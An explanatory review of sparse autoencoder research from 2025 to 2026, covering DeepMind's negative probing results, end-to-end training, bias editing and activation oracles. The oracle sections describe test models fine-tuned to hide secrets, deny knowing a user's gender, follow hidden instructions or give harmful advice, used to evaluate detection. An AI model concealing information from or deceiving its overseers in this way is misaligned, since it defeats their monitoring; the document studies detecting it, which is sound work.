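Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs, including Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether this work was proving useful. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. Even without beating the best baseline, an SAE that came close while working in a noticeably different way would have been encouraging.

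The task was to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful, regardless of whether the model complies. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and kept 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets. Some of these were harmful requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data. Others contained alarming text but made an innocent request, such as for a list of synonyms for the text's key words. A probe that had only learned to recognise alarming words, or one style of disguise, should therefore fail on these prompts.

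The team read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Ordinary linear probes reached 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

Probes on a single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. With around 20 latents, the SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had instead expected sparse probes to have an advantage in generalising to new kinds of prompt.

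The comparison may have been unfair to the original Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text with no replies from the chat model and so might have missed concepts specific to chat. To check this, the team trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones. Both helped, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the linear probe. Overall, though, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap, and several variations on it made no clear difference.

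The team also trained a full linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, which removes the restriction to a few latents. This probe scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activation for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. With a fine-tuned SAE, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039. So picking too few latents can't be the whole problem. The reconstruction keeps enough information to separate familiar prompts but loses some that the probe needs for unfamiliar ones.

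Smith and colleagues offered several possible reasons for this result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a good sparse probe. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or they may represent misleading patterns as clearly as the right ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the right ones. The team guessed that several of these were true, and said they had become more confused about whether even an ideal SAE should outperform other methods on this task.

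The task also left an SAE almost no room to do better on accuracy, because the linear probe scored 0.999. The result strongly supports using linear probes as monitors that need little compute, and it is a fair test of one claim about SAEs, on one concept and one model. It is weaker evidence about concepts that are hard to detect with linear probes.

SAEs did help with the experiment. Early on, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team cleaned up this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. They acknowledged that this tilted the comparison against SAEs, since the cleanup also helped the linear probes. They doubted they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. However, Kantamneni and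 colleagues had found similar flaws by looking at which ordinary texts most strongly activated a linear probe.

### What Google DeepMind concluded

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, at least for a while. They called their own probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and gave equal weight to others' findings. Besides Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, they cited negative results on unlearning and steering, and a study by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The one favourable probing result they discussed came from Anthropic, where SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting biological misuse. That advantage came from taking each latent's maximum over the prompt, and the team suspected that an attention-based probe would match it.

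The steering result came from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. They compared ways of making Gemma 2 models produce text about a given concept and ways of detecting concepts in text. Prompting was best at steering, and a simple difference between average activations was best at detection. SAEs were not competitive at either. A May 2026 steering result partly rebutted AxBench, so AxBench's ranking can no longer be assumed to hold for SAE steering in general.

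Smith and colleagues also discussed the successes, including Karvonen's. In their view, the few positive results with clear baselines "largely occur in somewhat niche or contrived settings". Their example was the concept "is a regex", which they thought an SAE could easily capture. "Niche" is a fair description of *Sieve*, but "contrived" is harder to defend because the problem came from a company. Still, the untested baseline and the lack of deployment make *Sieve* less of a success than its title suggests. More importantly, such successes were rare. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, people should not have to search so hard for tasks where they win. SAEBench also acknowledged that baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

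These results are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both Google DeepMind's report and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, and Nanda had also supervised SAEBench. But both had put a lot of work into SAEs, so they had more reason to hope SAEs would succeed than fail.

The Google DeepMind team still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring a failure that nobody understands, and said they might return to the subject. They did not think everyone should stop working on SAEs, but they thought the field had probably over-invested, and they no longer believed that a little more work would make models easy to interpret. They wanted remaining SAE research to focus less on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on fixing particular faults. Their example of progress was Matryoshka SAEs, which had reduced absorption.

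They worked on one such fault themselves. Researchers usually report how interpretable an SAE's latents are as a plain average over all of them, which can hide a serious failure. For example, an SAE might have 14,000 latents that each detect one pair of words, and 2,000 unreadable latents that are active on every token and do all the reconstruction. If the readable latents score 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.875. But if one word-pair latent is active on a typical token, someone who looks at that token will see 2,001 active latents and understand one. Weighting each latent by how often it is active gives a score of about 0.0005. The team recommended reporting both averages. They also changed the sparsity penalty to discourage latents that are active very often, which largely removed them but made reconstruction slightly worse.

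*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, took a similar position. It complained that most studies still judged SAEs by proxy metrics and that few compared them rigorously with standard methods. It accepted that some future kind of SAE might be useful for monitoring or controlling models, and that working towards one was reasonable, but it asked people to keep that hope separate from a belief that current SAEs are great.

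### Known and unknown concepts

Goodfire, an interpretability company that has used SAE probes to detect personal information for Rakuten, responded to the negative results by arguing that recent evaluations relied on well-defined tasks with good labels and little change between training and test data. Real applications are messier, it argued, so such tests might underestimate SAEs. This doesn't describe the two main studies very accurately, since Kantamneni and colleagues corrupted their labels on purpose and both teams tested on unfamiliar data. Goodfire may still be right that an SAE would do better in a particular messy application, but its general claim needs better support.

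Peng and colleagues give a more convincing answer in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a position paper for ICML 2026. They argue that the negative results mostly concern concepts that researchers had already chosen. Someone who wants to detect harmful intent can collect examples of it, and a method that learns from those examples has a natural advantage. An SAE offers thousands of candidate concepts that nobody had to choose in advance, so it should be more useful to people who don't yet know what they are looking for.

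The distinction fits most of the evidence. The SAE lost on harmful intent, which was a known concept, but found the question marks, which were an unknown one. *Sieve* fits less well, because regexes were a known concept. If its lead over the baselines is real, SAEs can sometimes help with known concepts too, at least where labelled data is inconvenient to collect. Kantamneni and colleagues' work also fits less well, because they made similar discoveries of unknown concepts by inspecting ordinary probes. But training a probe requires a labelled dataset, and someone exploring a large body of text may have no labels and not know which ones to make.

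Lewis Smith and Nanda, who contributed to Google DeepMind's report, later worked on this kind of use. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) represent texts by their SAE latents to analyse large collections, for example to find biases in training data or undesirable behaviour in a model's answers. The usual alternatives are to pay for a language model to annotate the texts, or to use ordinary embeddings, lists of numbers that give researchers little control over which properties they compare. The missing ground truth also matters less in this work. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that one set of texts contains more questions than another, the researcher can count the questions, whether or not the latent matches a concept the model really uses.

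## Karvonen's statements and work around and after the negative results, 2025 to 2026

Karvonen is not known to have replied directly to the negative results that Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025. His collected LessWrong comments contain no such reply as of November 2025.

An earlier paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reported in January 2025 that SAEs trained on a network with random weights score about as well on automated interpretability as SAEs trained on a real language model. Some people thought this seriously weakened the case for SAEs. In the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a user summarized replies on X by Karvonen, Marks and others. According to that summary, they accepted the results but thought the way the paper automated its interpretability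 scoring partly explained them.

That account is second-hand and merges several people's views. Another contributor to the thread gave a plausible mechanism. SAEs on random networks still find latents that activate on a single token, which are the easiest kind to explain whether or not the network has learned anything. SAEBench's comparison in March fits this, since trained and random networks differed only slightly on automated interpretability but clearly on sparse probing.

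### Cheap training, expensive evaluation

In early 2025 Karvonen was optimistic about how much SAEs could still improve. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked, in a comment on the SAEBench announcement by Karvonen and colleagues, whether automated AI scientists could use the benchmark to find better designs. Karvonen answered that there was "tons of low hanging fruit". He thought SAEs might be a good early target for automated research, especially if an agent only had to change the loss function, train an SAE and read off a score.

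Karvonen estimated that a training run cost about $1 for six SAEs at six levels of sparsity, each with about 16,000 latents, trained on 200 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B. He thought this was enough to test an idea such as the Matryoshka SAE. His comments came before Google DeepMind's report and concern a different question, since an SAE could improve a great deal and still perform worse than a linear probe.

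Chanin tried this kind of automated research in 2026. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, he had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve SAE performance on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The test model has about 16,000 known features, so a program can compute exactly how well an SAE's latents detect them. The best existing SAE design had an F1 score of 0.88, and a supervised probe reached 0.97. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes. Claude repeatedly proposed an idea, coded it, ran the experiment and wrote a report. With occasional hints from Chanin, its SAEs reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day.

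The idea that impressed Chanin most came from a 2010 paper that Claude found by itself. An ordinary SAE encodes an activation once. Claude's version then looks at what the reconstruction missed, encodes that too, and adds a fraction of the result to the first answer:

new h = old h + 0.3 × E(x − x̂)

In the toy SAE from the beginning, the "Paris" latent had an activation of 4.5 and the reconstruction missed x by (0.3, 0.4). Encoding this error gives "Paris" another 0.5, and 0.3 of that raises its activation to 4.65, closer to the correct value of 5. (The full method also chooses again which latents stay active.)

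Chanin could not confirm the gains on language models. The correction seemed to break language-model SAEs at the strength that had worked on synthetic data, and at lower strengths he could not tell an improvement from noise. SAEBench's metrics often moved in opposite directions. He said that testing one design change properly, with several random seeds and sparsity levels, could easily cost more than $1,000. He also suspected that Claude had partly fitted its methods to the one synthetic model.

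Karvonen was right that SAEs are cheap to train and that an agent with a clear score to optimise could make progress. But the $1 training cost does not cover a reliable evaluation of the SAEs. Claude succeeded on a benchmark with ground truth, and Chanin doubted it would have done as well with SAEBench.

### What a short finetune changes

In March 2025 Karvonen also published a single-author paper on SAE training. Most SAEs are trained to minimise squared error, which penalises two errors of the same size equally, even if one changes the model's predictions far more. "End-to-end" training adds a second term, the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

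The improvement is expensive. Every training step has to run the rest of the language model forwards and backwards, and researchers can no longer store activations once and reuse them for many SAEs. For six SAEs on a middle layer, collecting the activations could take up to 48 times as much computation. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, proposed ordinary training for most of the run, followed by a finetune with both terms on the last 25 million tokens:

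loss = ½ (squared error + α × KL), where α = squared error / KL

The program recalculates α for every batch. If the squared error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, then α is 200 and the loss is ½ (2 + 2) = 2. The two terms count equally and the total stays the same size as before, so a sparsity penalty tuned for the first stage should still work in the second.

The finetune closed 20 to 50% of the gap in prediction loss. For example, if replacing a model's activations with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.5, the finetune would reduce it to between 2.25 and 2.4. On Gemma-2-2B, the finetune matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels, in about half the time. It did worse at the sparsest level, 20 active latents per token.

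Other corrections, such as a small adapter placed after the SAE, gave similar gains, and combining them with the finetune added almost nothing. Even a very restricted update to the SAE's weights gave more than half the benefit. Karvonen concluded that ordinary training leaves a common, easily corrected error.

It is much less clear whether finetuning makes the SAEs more useful. On SAEBench, finetuned ReLU SAEs improved at sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse at SCR. TopK SAEs changed less, with small gains on SCR and TPP and losses on RAVEL and unlearning. Chanin later found TPP to be noisy, so the small changes deserve little weight. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start had similar prediction loss to the finetuned ones but scored notably lower on several metrics, including absorption.

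Karvonen left open whether the end-to-end SAEs were worse. He wrote that SAEBench gives higher scores to SAEs whose latents separate concepts neatly, but that a model's real representations may be more entangled. An SAE with lower scores might then be more faithful to the model. Without ground truth, neither prediction loss nor SAEBench can show which SAEs are more faithful.

Karvonen is cautious in the paper about practical value. He calls prediction loss a proxy for usefulness and suggests that the finetune could help with circuit analysis, which traces how a model's latents combine to produce an output. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct enters such an analysis as an unexplained "error node", often one of the most important parts, so a more accurate reconstruction should leave less unexplained. Karvonen did not test this, and he did not compare SAEs with simpler methods on any task.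 He cites neither Kantamneni and colleagues' paper nor Google DeepMind's report, although the report appeared only that month.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In June 2025 Karvonen and Marks studied demographic bias in language models that screen job applicants, a problem outside interpretability. Earlier work had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed the bias in controlled tests. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups despite the anti-bias prompts. Where bias appeared, it consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Models could infer a candidate's background from cues such as their college. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

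Their remedy starts with a simple synthetic dataset in which the demographic group is known. From the model's activations on this data they find directions that correlate with race and gender. They then use affine concept editing, which replaces an activation's component along such a direction d with a neutral value m:

x′ = x − (x·d)d + m d

The first part is the same subtraction that *Sieve* used for regexes. The last term matters because zero is not always a neutral value. For example, if the component averages 2 for one group and 6 for the other, removing it would leave an activation unlike either group's, while setting it to 4 puts both groups at the midpoint.

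The edit needs access to a model's activations, so it suits open models such as Gemma and Mistral. It typically reduced the bias to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of general performance. Reducing bias is a genuine downstream task, and the edit beat prompting, the obvious baseline. The result is evidence that reading and editing activations can be useful, but the method doesn't use an SAE.

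The paper's abstract gives no reason for using these directions instead of SAE latents. Race and gender are known concepts that are easy to label, so a supervised direction was a natural choice whatever Karvonen thought of SAEs. Still, the contrast with SCR is telling, since SCR had relied on SAE latents to remove gender.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen's next large project replaced the dictionary of latents with an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on an earlier method, LatentQA, by training oracles on much more varied data. Marks and Owain Evans jointly advised the project, and Kantamneni was a co-author.

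The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at an early layer the program adds one of the studied model's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different layers have a similar strength. The researchers then train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle has to predict the text just before or after the activations. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, and 64,000 concern the instructions the model was given. Training the oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

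The researchers tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One set of models gives hints about a word but never says it. Another has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it, and a third follows a hidden instruction in its prompt. The team collected activations while the model refused to reveal the secret, then asked the oracle what the secret was. The correct answer is known because other researchers fine-tuned the secrets into the models, much as the rules of chess supplied the correct board in Karvonen's 2024 work.

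The oracles beat every interpretability baseline on all three tasks. They scored 21% on the secret word, against 4% for the best such baseline, and 59% on the hidden instruction, against 52%, although prompting the model directly did even better on the instruction. For the user's gender, the best earlier interpretability method was based on SAEs, and the oracles beat it. On a fourth task, identifying the kind of harmful advice a model had been trained to give, the oracles tied with an existing method.

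Testing on known secrets still leaves some results ambiguous. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle only the activations on a person's name. Oracles for the open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to chance. The facts may barely have been present in the activations, in which case even a perfect oracle would have scored badly.

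The team also tried using SAEs to train the oracle. They generated about 45,000 explanations of latents for roughly $1,000 and turned these into 180,000 questions. The oracle became much better at describing latents, but gained little on the planted secrets and sometimes did slightly worse. Karvonen and colleagues left the SAE data out, citing limited benefit, added complexity and cost.

In their joint post on Anthropic's alignment blog, they describe oracles and SAEs as complementary. An SAE can in principle list everything in an activation, including things nobody thought to ask about, and takes almost no compute to run. An oracle answers only the question it is given and has to generate text each time. It might also be too capable. If a model's activations encode several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, the oracle might draw that conclusion itself and report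 it as the model's. However, an oracle can express ideas that no fixed set of latents covers, and a researcher can ask it a new question without training a new probe.

The baseline problem also came up in one informal example, where an oracle helped find false statements in a model's answer, but asking the model follow-up questions helped too. The paper concedes that activation-based methods may not offer enough advantage over simpler ones for some common tasks, and calls this a challenge for many interpretability methods. This is the closest Karvonen's later co-written work comes to the central complaint in the negative results, though the passage is about oracles.

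### Vague answers and nearby text

In March 2026, MATS researchers working under Nanda and Rajamanoharan reported that the released oracles were hard to use. A language model judge rated 49% of the answers on a varied set of reasoning problems as vague or generic. The oracles made up other answers. An oracle asked about arithmetic problems kept answering "10" or "12", whether the true result was −8,369 or 138.

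Their most serious criticism concerns text inversion. Oracles learn to reconstruct the words around an activation, so an oracle can often answer a question by recovering nearby text and paraphrasing it. To control for this, the team gave a model problems that were either complete or missing a key number. They picked fragments of its reasoning that occurred in both cases, such as "No, because it's a". The words were identical, so only the activations could show whether something was missing. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified the missing information.

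The worry about excessive capability also applied to another test, in which the team asked an oracle what a Chinese model was concealing about politically sensitive events. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of that model and had the same knowledge, and it sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. More encouragingly, when the researchers weakly steered a model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader of the output could.

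Jan Bauer and colleagues tried to fix these problems in a follow-up published in June 2026. Karvonen mentored the project, and Bauer and Celeste De Schamphelaere did the experiments and writing. The most effective change was a new set of training questions. A language model splits another model's written reasoning in two and writes questions about the second part. The questions are meant to be ones that the first part's text doesn't answer but its activations might. The team also trained on the model's own writing, supplied activations from five layers at once and injected them more strongly.

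Together these changes raised the average score on AObench, the team's new set of eleven tests, from 0.24 to 0.44, where chance is zero. The score for avoiding invented answers rose from 69% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. They also defend some of the original oracles, which had looked useless at detecting flattery because they nearly always answered "No". Their relative confidence in "Yes" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. This doesn't fully answer the critics, who had themselves reported an AUROC of 0.60, although on only 20 prompts.

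Evaluation remains difficult. Several AObench tests have definite answers, but those for vagueness and invention depend on language-model judges, which the team found noisy. Linear probes are again a hard baseline. Oracles that the team trained on specific tasks consistently matched probes but never clearly beat them. Bauer and colleagues also once trained a model on the preceding text, without activations, and it performed about as well as an oracle, though they don't consider this strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles could still help establish what a particular activation contains, but they would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

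When the follow-up came out, Karvonen (2026) singled out its advice on consensus sampling, which means asking the oracle the same question several times and keeping only answers that recur. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 47% of the time. When the team required at least eight of ten answers to agree, they kept 19% of the cases, and 94% of those were right. They could measure accuracy because they knew the secret words. Agreement is less reassuring when nobody knows the answer, since an oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem would also be consistent.
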